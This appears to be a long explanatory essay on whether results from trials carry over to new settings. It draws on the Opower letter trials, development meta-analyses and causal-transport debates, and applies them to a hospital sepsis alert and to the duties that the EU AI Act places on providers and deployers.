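The utilities had hired a company called Opower to send customers a two-page letter. A bar graph compares the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and the second page usually gives energy-saving tips. The letters go to randomly chosen households, and only about 0.6% of recipients opt out in the first year. The programme varies little between sites apart from the utility's name and how often the letter arrives. Allcott adjusted for frequency, so differences in the programme can explain little of the difference in results.

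Across all the sites, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.31% in the first year, about as much as switching off a 60-watt bulb for eight hours a day. The results ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%, a far wider range than sampling error could explain.

Allcott then asked what someone who had only the first ten trials would have predicted for the other 101. The ten trials came with records on 508,295 households, including their past electricity use, income, house size and type of heating. One prediction used a regression that let the letters' effect vary with household characteristics. The other gave some households more weight so that the average characteristics in the first ten trials matched those at the later sites.

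| | Average reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.7% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by regression | 1.9% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by reweighting | 1.7% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.3% |

In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The regression's forecast was further off than the unadjusted result. In the first ten trials, homes with electric heating had saved about one percentage point more than others. These homes made up 12% of the early households and 36% of the later ones, which raised the regression's forecast, but the true effect was lower. Allcott's separate predictions for each later site had no correlation with the results.

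### Why half a million household records did not help

Reweighting by household characteristics applies the basic transport formula. It works if the letter has the same effect on similar households at early and later sites, an assumption Allcott calls external unconfoundedness. The assumption failed because the sites differed in other ways that affected how households responded.

Some of those differences were between utilities. Customers of investor-owned utilities saved less than others, perhaps because they trust the company less and give its letters less attention. Ownership is the same for every customer of a utility, so the half a million household records contained at most ten observations of it. More detailed analysis of the households would not have solved the problem. When Allcott used full household data and more flexible methods to predict each of the ten early sites from the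 other nine, the error fell by only about 5%.

Data on the utilities helped more, but could not fully explain why later programmes had smaller effects. Programmes that started a year later had effects about 0.18 percentage points smaller, even after Allcott accounted for which households each utility had enrolled first. The utilities' size, ownership, other energy programmes and customer attitudes explained just under a third of that decline. Allcott therefore doubts that even 111 trials can give an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

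To carry a result from one site to another, an analyst must assume that similar people respond equally at both. Trials at many sites allow a weaker assumption, that the tested sites have the same average effect as the untested ones after adjusting for who lives there. Drawing the sites at random makes this likely, but letting sites volunteer does not. Given how much the Opower results varied, the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically have been about 0.14 percentage points away from the average of all 111. The average of the first ten sites actually tested was about 0.4 points away.

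Random selection is hard because sites can refuse. Researchers evaluating an American job-training programme in the 1980s had hoped to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed to take part.

None of this led Allcott to give up on trials. Estimates without a randomised control group, such as a comparison of electricity use before and after the letters, did worse than trial results from other sites, even when they came from the site in question. (Pritchett and Sandefur, two development economists, have argued the reverse for other programmes.)

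### How the early sites had been selected

Site selection bias arises when a programme's effect in a place is related to the chance that someone adopts or tests it there. Some of the selection at Opower was deliberate, as utilities often began with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save, and extended the programme to other customers if it worked. On average, each new group at a utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the group before it. Starting where a programme works best is sensible, but it makes the first results a poor forecast of later ones.

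The selection between utilities was largely accidental. Opower's founders began with personal contacts and cold calls, and talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to agree, and their customers also responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had reported good results and conservation rules had tightened. According to Opower's president, neither the company nor the utilities had much idea at first where the letters would work best. An evaluator who finds no sign of cherry-picking therefore can't conclude that the test sites are representative.

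Allcott found similar patterns among lenders and hospitals. Of 1,903 microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people, about 2% had worked with researchers on randomised trials. These partners differed from the rest on six of the eight characteristics Allcott compared; for example, they were older and larger, and had fewer staff per borrower. American hospitals that had hosted a trial of a surgical or radiation procedure were more often in cities and richer counties than hospitals that had hosted none. The host hospitals also performed more operations, and fewer of their patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia died.

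The difference can matter to patients. In the 1990s, two large trials tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a diseased artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and institutions with low death rates could take part. The operation worked fairly well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

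### How well one evaluation predicts another

Development programmes with the same name usually differ more than Opower's letters did. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) studied 635 evaluations, 474 of them randomised trials, of 20 types of programme. The evaluations came from AidGrade, an organisation Vivalt founded to collect such results. Vivalt grouped them by programme and outcome. One group covered the effect on school enrolment of conditional cash transfers, which are payments to families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school.

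The analysis separates real differences between places from chance differences between samples:

Y_i = θ_i + ε_i, where θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²)

Y_i is the effect that study i reports, θ_i is the true effect in that place, and ε_i is sampling error. The true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Larger samples reduce the sampling error but leave τ unchanged, so τ limits how well results from one place can predict results in another.

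In the median group, a prediction about another study had the right sign 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. The two figures are consistent, since about 68% of true effects are positive if they average 1 point and have a standard deviation of 2.15. Sampling error accounted for only 9% of the variation, so larger trials would not have made the results much more alike. *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, gives slightly worse figures from the version published in 2020, with the right sign 61% of the time and an error of about 249%.

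Some programmes were much more predictable than others. The predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time for the effects of bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on enrolment and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, it was right only slightly more than half the time. Place does not explain all the variation within a group, because programmes with the same label can differ in what they provide.

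Meager (2015), in *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about microfinance. Meager combined seven randomised trials of access to small loans and found 60% pooling on average. Pooling is a measure of how far a statistical model moves each site's estimate towards the average of all sites. In Vivalt's notation, with σ² for the variance of the sampling error, the usual formula is

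pooling = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

If one site's estimate is 10 and the overall average is 4, 60% pooling moves the estimate to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. Vivalt's figure of 9% for sampling error corresponds to 9% pooling, which would move it only to about 9.5. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), a survey of methods, describes Meager's finding as "remarkable consistency" across the trials.

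Meager criticised earlier reviews, including an earlier version of Vivalt's, for treating sampling error as real variation, but Vivalt's 2019 figures separate the two. The findings can also be reconciled. Meager estimated that access to microcredit probably has a small positive effect but could not rule out a negative one. If the true effects are all close to zero, they can be similar in size while their signs remain hard to predict. A lender could then expect from the trials that its loans will not transform borrowers' incomes, without knowing whether they will slightly help or harm them.

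High pooling can also mean that the trials were too imprecise to reveal differences between the sites. All seven trials needed a lender willing to take part, and Allcott's comparison suggests that such lenders are unusual. Meager claims consistency only among comparable sites.

Almost all the differences Meager detected came from the 27% of households that already ran a business before the loans arrived. The effect on those households varied from site to site, but it was much the same everywhere for other households. To predict the average effect in a new town, a lender would therefore need to know both how many households there own a business and how those households respond to the loans.

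### Which differences between places matter

Seven trials are too few to show which characteristics of a place make results hard to transfer. In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018) found many more comparisons in census records. In most countries, chance largely decides whether a couple's first two children are the same sex, and parents with two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. The team measured this effect in 142 censuses from 61 countries. It averaged about 4 percentage points but, according to a summary by the IGC, a research centre, ranged from slightly below zero to 15.

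The team predicted the effect in each census from the effects in the others. Adjusting for the mothers' ages and both parents' education reduced the error somewhat. Adjusting for characteristics of the country, such as income per person and the share of women in paid work, reduced it much more. They also predicted how having two children of the same sex affected whether mothers worked. The data on individuals hardly improved those predictions, but the data on countries still improved them a great deal. Like Opower's household records, the census data described individuals in detail but left out much of what differed between places.

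Geographic distance was a poor guide to how well the effect on having a third child would transfer. Among countries in the same region, the prediction error rose clearly only beyond about 10,000 km. Differences in education and income were more informative. When mothers' education differed by half a point on a four-point scale, the error grew by about 7 percentage points, which is more than the average effect. But when the researchers considered all the differences together, only the mothers' ages and the country's fertility rate were clearly related to the error. Richer countries also tend to have more education, older mothers and fewer children, so it is hard to tell from the data which of these matters.

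According to the IGC summary, results from a neighbouring country in the same year predicted a country's results better than its own results from an earlier census, which was usually at least ten years old. A hospital could face a similar choice between an old test of a model on its own patients and a recent test at a similar hospital.

Predictions became clearly more accurate as censuses accumulated. The researchers built a model to choose the most comparable earlier census for each new one. From 1985 onwards, when 54 samples were available, the model's average error in any year was between −3 and +2 percentage points. An error of 2 or 3 points is still large when the average effect is 4 points.

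### When a different organisation runs the programme

The census study could not test whether results depend on who runs a programme, because nobody administers the sex of a couple's children. Evidence on this comes from a Kenyan programme that gave schools contract teachers, who are typically hired by schools for a fixed term outside the civil service. Peters, Langbein and Roberts (2017) report in *Generalization in the Tropics* that Duflo and colleagues found benefits when a non-governmental organisation (NGO) ran the programme, but the benefits did not reappear when Bold and colleagues tested it with the national government in charge. Vivalt cites the trial by Bold and colleagues as an example of different effects in the same place.

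Bold and colleagues concluded that expanding such a programme requires understanding everything that happens between the decision to fund it and the classroom. A ministry may have little capacity to carry it out or may face political pressure, and teachers may respond differently to a ministry than to an NGO. The two organisations delivered different treatments under the same policy name, and reweighting the pupils by age or family income would not correct for that difference.

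In Vivalt's collection, programmes run by governments had smaller effects on average than those run by academics or NGOs, which suggests that the Kenyan case is not a fluke. This comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, because governments may run different programmes or work in harder places.

Researchers who publish trials rarely discuss this problem. Peters and colleagues read all 54 randomised evaluations of policies in developing countries that eight leading economics journals published between 2009 and 2014. They found that 96% drew conclusions about people outside the study.

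| What the article discusses | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| The wider population, or limits on generalising to it* | 77% |
| How effects might change in the long run | 46% |
| What might happen if the programme grew | 44% |
| How the trial's version of the programme differed from a real-world one | 20% |

*Share of the 52 articles that generalised.

The last row is the most troubling, because researchers or NGOs ran more than 60% of the programmes and may have taken more care than a government department would.

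The reviewers scored generously, counting any mention of an issue, however brief. They also asked the lead authors to check the answers. They received replies for 36 articles, which changed only 9 of 378 answers. The review measures what researchers wrote, so an article that doesn't mention an issue may still describe a result that would hold elsewhere, though readers would have a harder time finding out. Peters and colleagues recommend a standard checklist, like the one medical journals use for reporting trials.

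### How far the parallel with AI providers goes

A company that tests a sepsis alert has reasons to choose unusual hospitals, much as Opower began with unusual utilities. It needs partners with good electronic records, staff who can run an evaluation and some interest in the product, and large teaching hospitals are more likely to have all three. Adding more such hospitals would make the results more precise without making the sites more representative.

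A large number of patients can hide how few hospitals a company has studied. If it tests the alert on 200,000 patients at three hospitals, it has only three observations of anything that varies by hospital, such as how quickly the laboratory returns results. A buyer should therefore ask how many hospitals the company included and how it found them, as well as how many patients.

The parallel is weaker in what the tests measure. Economists estimate what a programme changes, while providers of predictive models mostly report how accurate the predictions are. Researchers measuring the effect of an energy letter must compare households that received it with similar ones that did not. A hospital can check the company's accuracy figures without a trial, because it needs only the model's predictions and its own patients' outcomes.

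Selection may also bias accuracy in a different direction from effects. Opower's early sites had larger effects than later ones, partly because their customers cared more about saving energy. Enthusiastic nurses could likewise make an alert more useful at the hospitals that test it first. But their enthusiasm would not make sepsis easier to predict in a silent test, and Epic's model did not always do worse outside the company's own test sites.

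The Kenyan result is mainly a warning about claims that an alert saves lives, because that benefit depends on the staff as well as the model. A provider that ran a randomised trial to measure that benefit would face the economists' problem in full, because the hospitals that volunteered would probably be the ones with enough staff to respond to alerts.

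## How much must one know before carrying a result over?

The transport formula would have predicted the later Opower results correctly if Allcott had known everything that made one utility's customers respond differently from another's, but half a million household records did not contain that information. Economists, philosophers and statisticians disagree about how much of it an analyst needs, where it can come from, and whether a flawed local study can be a better guide than an excellent trial somewhere else.

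### Support factors

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright made the best-known case for caution in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). They argue that a cause usually works only when the other conditions it needs, called support factors, are present. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if the wiring is faulty and something nearby catches fire.

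They express the idea in an equation, which in simplified form is

Y_i = β_i T_i + other causes, where β_i = θ(w_i)

T_i is 1 if person i receives the treatment and 0 if not, and β_i is the treatment's effect on that person. The function θ gives that effect from the person's support factors, w_i. A trial estimates the average of β_i, which is the same in two populations only if their support factors have the same net effect on average. Suppose a sepsis alert helps only when a nurse is free to respond. If a nurse is free for 60% of alerts at the trial hospitals and 20% at a smaller one, and nothing else differs, the average benefit at the smaller hospital will be a third as large.

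Reweighting could correct for this, but Deaton and Cartwright point out that the analyst must weight by all the genuine support factors and no other variables. The factors must also occur in both places, so a trial in a period of low inflation may be of little help in predicting results when inflation is high. Finally, the same equation must hold in both places. Pressing a toaster's lever toasts bread, but pressing a car's accelerator, which is also a lever, does not, and reweighting cannot correct for that difference.

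Expanding a programme can also change its effect. Fertiliser may make each cocoa grower in a trial better off, but if every grower uses it, the larger harvest can lower the price enough to leave them all worse off. Similarly, an alert that works in a few wards by summoning a rapid-response team could work less well across the whole hospital if the team cannot serve every ward.

Deaton and Cartwright think that some results do carry over. Conditional cash transfers have worked in many countries, and they explain this by the conditions the transfers depend on. Parents must want money and not object too strongly to schooling or vaccination, schools and clinics must be close enough and have enough staff, and whoever runs the scheme must care about the families. Many countries meet these conditions, which is a better reason to expect success in the next country than a count of earlier successes.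 Such a count can mislead, as it did Bertrand Russell's chicken, who was fed by the farmer every morning until the day he wrung her neck.

The name given to a treatment may not identify the feature that caused the effect. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), replying to critics in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, note that it takes theory and evidence to show that it does. Social scientists call this match construct validity, and Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Necessity of Construct and External Validity for Generalized Causal Claims*, treat it as a requirement alongside external validity. If "the alert" reduced deaths in a trial, the cause might have been the score, the training that came with it, or the extra attention from researchers. A hospital that buys only the software needs to know which of these it was.

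### Pearl's reply

Deaton and Cartwright accept that Pearl and Bareinboim's methods go further than reweighting. But they object, crediting Muller with the point, that the methods bring back the problem trials are supposed to avoid, because the analyst must start from a complete and correct account of the causal structure.

Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, agrees that trials deserve no special status but disputes this point. A trial removes the influence of hidden factors on who receives a treatment, while transport methods deal with differences between populations. Researchers may know a good deal about those differences even if they know nothing about the hidden factors. For instance, they partly control recruitment for a trial but have no control over why patients elsewhere choose a drug.

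Pearl also relies on the completeness result, which identifies the assumptions an analyst needs. If an assumption is necessary, an analyst cannot avoid it by calling it too strong, unless another assumption can replace it. Pearl therefore considers the problem of generalising results mathematically "solved".

The age example supports Pearl on the first point, because the analyst can leave the hidden causes of treatment unexplained and so needs much less than a complete causal account. Deaton and Cartwright reply that knowing some differences between two populations is not enough, because leaving out a selection node also assumes that a mechanism is the same in both. They want to know what would justify believing the facts that the theorems require for a correct prediction. They add that the framework excludes causes that act on each other simultaneously, as supply, demand and price do.

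These positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests. A hospital can use a diagram to work out that the company's result carries over if patients with the same records respond equally well to treatment in both places. This condition is much more useful than asking whether the hospitals are "similar", because doctors can look for reasons why it might be false. No algorithm can settle whether it is true, because that depends on medicine and local practice.

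### Russian roulette in two cities

Anders Huitfeldt, an epidemiologist, raises a different objection in the seminar abstract *A new approach to effect heterogeneity for binary outcomes*. Huitfeldt calls selection diagrams elegant but says they require the analyst to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, not just the variables associated with the treatment's effect. In the slides, Huitfeldt adds that realistic settings often violate the diagrams' assumptions.

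*Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately absurd example from Huitfeldt. Los Angeles runs a randomised trial of Russian roulette, in which 17.5% of the players die, compared with 1% of the control group. New York forbids the game, and 5% of its people die over the same period. Its mayor wants to know how many would die if everyone had to play.

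New York's higher death rate calls for a selection node on death. Since nobody has recorded why the rates differ, the standard theory finds no formula. Yet the answer seems obvious. A six-chamber revolver kills one player in six in either city, so 5% of New Yorkers would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the other 95%:

5% + (1/6 × 95%) = 20.8%

The trial data give the same fraction. In Los Angeles, 99% of people would have survived without playing, and the game raised deaths by 16.5 percentage points, which is a sixth of 99%. The prediction depends on assuming that this fraction, rather than some other measure of the effect, stays the same.

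| What stays the same in both cities | Predicted deaths in New York |
|---|---|
| The increase in deaths, 16.5 percentage points | 21.5% |
| The ratio of deaths with and without the game, 17.5 to 1 | 87.5% |
| The share of would-be survivors whom the game kills, one in six | 20.8% |

In *The Choice of Effect Measure for Binary Outcomes*, Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018) base their alternative on shares of this last kind, which they call counterfactual outcome state transition parameters. If background knowledge suggests that such a share is the same in two populations, an analyst can carry it over without recording everything else that affects the outcome.

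In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Carlos Cinelli and Pearl answer that selection diagrams seem to fail here only because the analyst has left out what is known about how the causes combine. Their paper adds this knowledge by splitting death into two causes. H is 1 if a person's other health problems would be fatal, and B is 1 if the bullet is in line with the barrel. With X = 1 for playing, the equation is

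Y = H or (X and B)

The selection node now points at H instead of at death. B has no selection node because the diagram assumes that revolvers have the same number of chambers in both cities. H and B are not linked, because a person's health does not affect where the bullet stops. Someone who would survive without playing therefore has the same chance of dying from the game in either city. Huitfeldt and colleagues need this invariance, which now follows from a stated mechanism.

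The equation also implies that the game never saves anyone. With a real treatment, an analyst might be less sure that the effect goes in only one direction. If the game could save some people who would otherwise die, and the share it saves and the share it kills were each the same in both cities, New York's death rate would be between 16.8% and 20.8%.

Cinelli and Pearl tried the method on three trials of vitamin A supplements for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, deaths fell from 10.6 to 7.8 per 1,000. In West Java, 45.9 children per 1,000 died without supplements. Assuming that supplements never kill, the method predicted about 33 deaths per 1,000 with them, and the West Java trial found 32. The prediction was imprecise, though, with a 95% interval of 25 to 44. If supplements never kill, the method simply predicts the same percentage cut in deaths in both places, which many doctors would have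 tried anyway.

Cinelli and Pearl use the diagram to show that the invariance behind this shortcut breaks down if children also die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect. Suppose supplements prevent 27% of deaths in a place where measles and diarrhoea cause every death. Where accidents cause half of the deaths, supplements would prevent only about 13.5%.

Huitfeldt is right that a coarse diagram can rule out a prediction that common sense supports, and Cinelli and Pearl are right that a constant share needs a reason, which a finer diagram can supply. But few treatments have a mechanism as simple as a revolver's. For a sepsis alert, nobody can write an equation for exactly how staffing, antibiotics and illness combine to cause a death.

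### A biased local estimate or an unbiased distant one

A hospital might also have a rough estimate of its own. Suppose an alert would really save 4 lives per 1,000 septic patients there. Comparing the wards that have adopted it with those that haven't gives an estimate of 6, which is too high because the adopting wards were already better run. A careful trial at distant hospitals gave an estimate of 9, which was correct for those hospitals.

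The poor local study is wrong by 2 and the excellent trial is wrong by 5, so anyone who always prefers randomised evidence would use the less accurate estimate.

Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, examine what someone who trusts the distant trial must believe about the local estimates. If the true effect here is 9, the local comparison is 3 too low. If a second hospital's ward comparison gives 12, applying 9 there implies that its estimate is 3 too high. The person must therefore believe that the alert has the same effect everywhere, but that the selection of wards differs enough between hospitals to reverse the direction of the bias. Reviews of evidence rarely state or defend this assumption, and Pritchett and Sandefur call claims that rest on it logically incoherent.

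That is too strong, because effects can be constant while selection varies. A drug might act on the same biology everywhere even though doctors in one town give it to the sickest patients and doctors in another give it to the healthiest. But the constant effect is an assumption, and randomising patients in one place provides no evidence for it.

The distant trial is more useful if its researchers also report what a simple comparison of wards would have shown there. If that comparison gave 11, it was 2 higher than the trial's result of 9. A hospital that expects the same bias at home can subtract 2 from its own 6 and get the correct answer of 4. If the comparison had given 7, the hospital would have added 2 and got 8. This method carries over the bias instead of the effect, so the hospital still needs a reason to think that the two places are alike.

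In general, the local estimate is the better guide if its bias is smaller than the difference between the true effects in the two places:

|bias here| < |effect there − effect here|

A hospital knows neither quantity, but it may know their typical sizes. Let b be the typical size of the local bias and τ the standard deviation of true effects between places. If the places are a random sample and the studies are large enough to ignore sampling error, the average squared errors are

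- local estimate: b²
- one distant trial: 2τ²
- average of many distant trials: τ²

The factor of 2 is there because the trial site and the target both differ from the average. With a typical bias of 2, the local estimate is more accurate than a single distant trial if τ is more than about 1.4, and more accurate than the average of many trials if τ is more than 2. Sampling error adds to the error of each estimate, which often puts a small hospital's own study at a disadvantage. Site selection bias also adds to the error of the trials.

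Studies of class size give a real example. In a Tennessee trial, ten fewer pupils per class raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In an Indian trial, the same reduction lowered scores by about 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. Ordinary Indian school data suggested a fall of 0.03. An Indian official who relied on the Tennessee result would have been off by about 0.33, and one who relied on the ordinary data by about 0.04. The Indian trial is only indirect evidence on class size, because its classes shrank when the weakest pupils left for remedial lessons, which also changed the mix of pupils.

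Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, made a similar comparison for private and public schools in many countries. Under assumptions Pritchett considers plausible, relying only on rigorous studies from elsewhere gave a typical error three times as large as using each country's own biased estimate. Pritchett reports that local estimates also did better for microcredit and class size. Neither kind of evidence is always better, since Allcott found that trials from other sites did better for energy letters.

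### Trials at willing sites

Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, gives a reason why even many trials might not solve the problem. When a treatment has a real chance of making things worse and a site's managers decide whether to adopt it, managers who expect harm will probably refuse both to adopt the treatment and to host a trial.

Suppose an alert saves an average of 4 lives per 1,000 septic patients across all hospitals, but 7 at the hospitals willing to try it. A trial at a willing hospital will tend to find 7. Repeating it at other willing hospitals will not bring the result closer to 4.

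A simple comparison of hospitals that use the alert with those that do not has the same bias of +3. It has a second bias if the two groups' death rates would have differed even without the alert. If the hospitals that use the alert would have lost 2 more patients per 1,000 than the others without it, the comparison gives 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. Randomisation removes the second bias, but in this example that bias partly cancelled the first, so the estimate rises to 7, further from the true effect of 4.

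The biases can just as easily add up. If the adopting hospitals would have lost 2 fewer patients, the comparison gives 9, and the trial's result is closer. Ahlin's model shows that the simple comparison can be more accurate than the trial, but a hospital won't usually know whether it is. The model assumes that managers choose trials and ordinary adoption for similar reasons, and Ahlin has no new data to test it. The argument is more useful to hospitals that would have refused the trial. They have good reason to doubt that its result applies to them, and the same statistical principles that favour randomisation support their doubt.

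### Making the judgement explicit

Some economists accept that a claim about a new setting goes beyond the data, and try to make the claim easier to criticise. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg (2016) propose that researchers speculate openly, saying where they expect a result to hold and keeping these predictions separate from their findings. *The trials of randomized control* (Basu, 2018) cites them for the view that external validity is inherently subjective. Deaton and Cartwright reject that description. They argue that experiments, observations and theory support predictions about new cases throughout the natural sciences, and that few people call those predictions subjective.

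The proposal is useful whichever side is right. A company could write that it expects at least one alert in five to be correct at any hospital where 4% of patients develop sepsis and blood counts come back within an hour. A hospital could then check whether it meets those conditions and, later, whether the prediction came true. It could check neither if the company claimed only that the alert "performs well in diverse settings".

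Bates and Glennerster (2017), in *The Generalizability Puzzle*, suggest making the decision in four steps. The analyst breaks the theory behind a programme into separate links, then checks whether local conditions suit it. The analyst then asks how strong the general evidence is for the behaviour the programme relies on, and whether the local organisation can carry the programme out. For a sepsis alert, the links might be that the score rises before staff suspect sepsis, a nurse sees it, a doctor orders antibiotics sooner, and earlier antibiotics save lives. The last link can draw on medical research from many countries. The hospital has to check the others itself, but can do so without waiting to count deaths. The steps are easier to follow than a selection diagram, but they require the same kind of knowledge and do not reveal hidden common causes.

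Models that combine results from many sites give a prediction interval for a new site. If the average effect is 5, the standard deviation between sites (τ) is 2 and the model has estimated both precisely, about 95% of new sites should have effects between 1 and 9. Suzuki and VanderWeele, in *Mechanisms and uncertainty in randomized controlled trials*, defend using such an interval when the new setting resembles a random draw from the types of setting in the studies. Deaton and Cartwright ask what those types are, and in what respects a new setting must be similar. A hospital with no night-time laboratory can't assume that it belongs to the same group as 20 teaching hospitals. For a hospital that plausibly does belong, a wide interval is a good reason to test locally.

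### What data can refute

One can check some parts of a selection diagram against existing records, but other parts concern outcomes that nobody has yet observed in the target population.

| Assumption | Data that could refute it |
|---|---|
| Two recorded variables are unrelated once a third is known | Records of all three from either population |
| A recorded input depends on its recorded causes in the same way in both places | Inputs from both populations |
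| Only prevalence differs | The provider's test results and the target's inputs, in some cases |
| Only the input mix differs | Outcomes from the target |
| Similar people respond equally to treatment | Outcomes under treatment and without it in the target |

Suppose a diagram allows the hospitals to differ in age but assumes that people of the same age are equally likely to have kidney disease at either hospital. Records from both hospitals can refute this assumption without any data on sepsis. If the rates at a given age differ, the diagram is wrong somewhere, although the cause might be a hidden factor or a difference in how the hospitals record kidney disease.

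Inputs can sometimes rule out pure prevalence shift as well. An alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity must flag between 10% and 80% of patients, whatever the prevalence. If it flags 5% of a large number of patients at a hospital, something other than prevalence has changed. A share inside the range does not show that only prevalence differs.

The assumption of pure covariate shift allows the mix of inputs to differ in any way, so no such check exists for it, and only outcomes from the target can refute it.

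A hospital that has not adopted a treatment can still compare its untreated patients' outcomes with those of the trial's control group. In the roulette example, death rates of 1% and 5% among people who did not play ruled out a diagram with no differences between the cities. Equal rates would have been reassuring, but they would not have shown that the treatment works equally well in both cities, because people can have the same risk without treatment and respond to it differently.

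Several trials can also test whether an effect is constant among the places that ran them. Cinelli and Pearl add a roulette trial in Chicago, where 25% of players and 10% of non-players die. These figures fit a game that kills one in six players who would otherwise have survived and saves nobody. If only 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, the two trials would be consistent only if the game killed 203% of the people who were going to die anyway. That is impossible, so the analyst would have to drop the assumption that the shares are the same in both cities. Even if the trials passed this test, they would not show that New York's revolvers have six chambers.

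A deployer that can collect outcomes may need far fewer of them to refute an assumption than to measure performance precisely. Suppose a hospital relies on the company's figure that 47% of flagged patients have sepsis. It runs the alert silently, follows up the first 50 flagged patients and finds that 7 have sepsis. If the company's figure applied there, about 23 or 24 should have had it, and the chance of finding 7 or fewer would be less than one in 100,000. If the alert flags 11.4% of patients, the hospital would need about 440 patients to get 50 flagged ones, compared with roughly 12,300 to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. To learn how many patients with sepsis the alert had missed, the hospital would also have to follow up patients it did not flag.

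## How does European law divide the duty between provider and deployer?

A hospital can check cheaply whether the company's figure holds for its own patients, but the European Union's AI Act does not yet require anyone to do so. The Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed those duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, which include medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has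 been published.

The later date would normally apply to a sepsis alert. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from an independent assessor, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. If the company sells the alert for emergency triage, which Annex III covers, the earlier date may apply. The medical device rules already require the company to evaluate the alert clinically and monitor it after sale.

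Some alerts may never come under the new duties. The Act exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the 2026 amendments, the decisive date is when the first copy of that type and model went on sale. If the company first sells its alert in January 2027 and a private hospital buys an identical copy in 2031, neither would have the Act's high-risk duties. Using the alert on a new kind of patient does not change its design, so it could spread to populations the company never tested and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

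### Which population the provider must test on

For alerts that the Act does cover, its rule on data comes closest to a rule on distribution shift. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10*, part of the Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the amended text, which requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used, as far as that purpose requires.

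How much the provider must do therefore depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material. A company that limits its alert to adults in teaching hospitals with a night-time laboratory needs data only from that setting. But it cannot write that limit into the instructions while advertising the alert to every hospital, because the advertisements also help determine the intended purpose.

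Even a broad intended purpose does not oblige the company to test at each buyer's site. Article 10 allows a provider to combine data sets, and the combined data can represent a market without matching any single hospital in it. Suppose the company tests its alert on equal numbers of patients from hospitals where 2% have sepsis and hospitals where 10% do. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 34% of flagged patients in the combined data have sepsis. The figure is 14% at the hospitals with the lower rate and 47% at those with the higher rate.

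Article 42(1) makes part of this duty easier to meet. If a provider trained and tested its system on data that reflect the intended setting, authorities presume that the system complies with Article 10(4), the paragraph on settings. The presumption covers only the data, so an alert that did badly on suitable data would still benefit from it, though it might fail the separate requirement for accuracy.

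The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its lifecycle. The article sets no minimum, and what is appropriate depends on the intended purpose. It also requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in the system's surroundings. A thermometer that reads half a degree low could count as such a fault. A low rate of sepsis at the hospital is harder to fit under the rule, because nothing there has gone wrong. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they say had received little attention.

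The 2026 amendments also make it easier for a provider to test at a buyer's hospital before sale. Article 60, which allows trials of unreleased systems in real conditions, used to cover only Annex III systems and now also covers medical devices. A provider may run such a trial with a prospective deployer, subject to the medical device rules, but is not required to.

### Monitoring after the sale

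Article 72 comes nearest to requiring someone to measure performance on deployers' patients. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, to judge whether the system still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

Article 72 does not expressly require results for each site, so a provider could satisfy a duty like this with pooled figures. Suppose 50 hospitals of equal size use a sepsis alert. At 49 of them, 10% of patients have sepsis and 47.1% of alerts are correct. At the last one, 2% have sepsis and 14% of alerts are correct. Across all 50, 46.6% of alerts are correct, so the provider would see almost no change.

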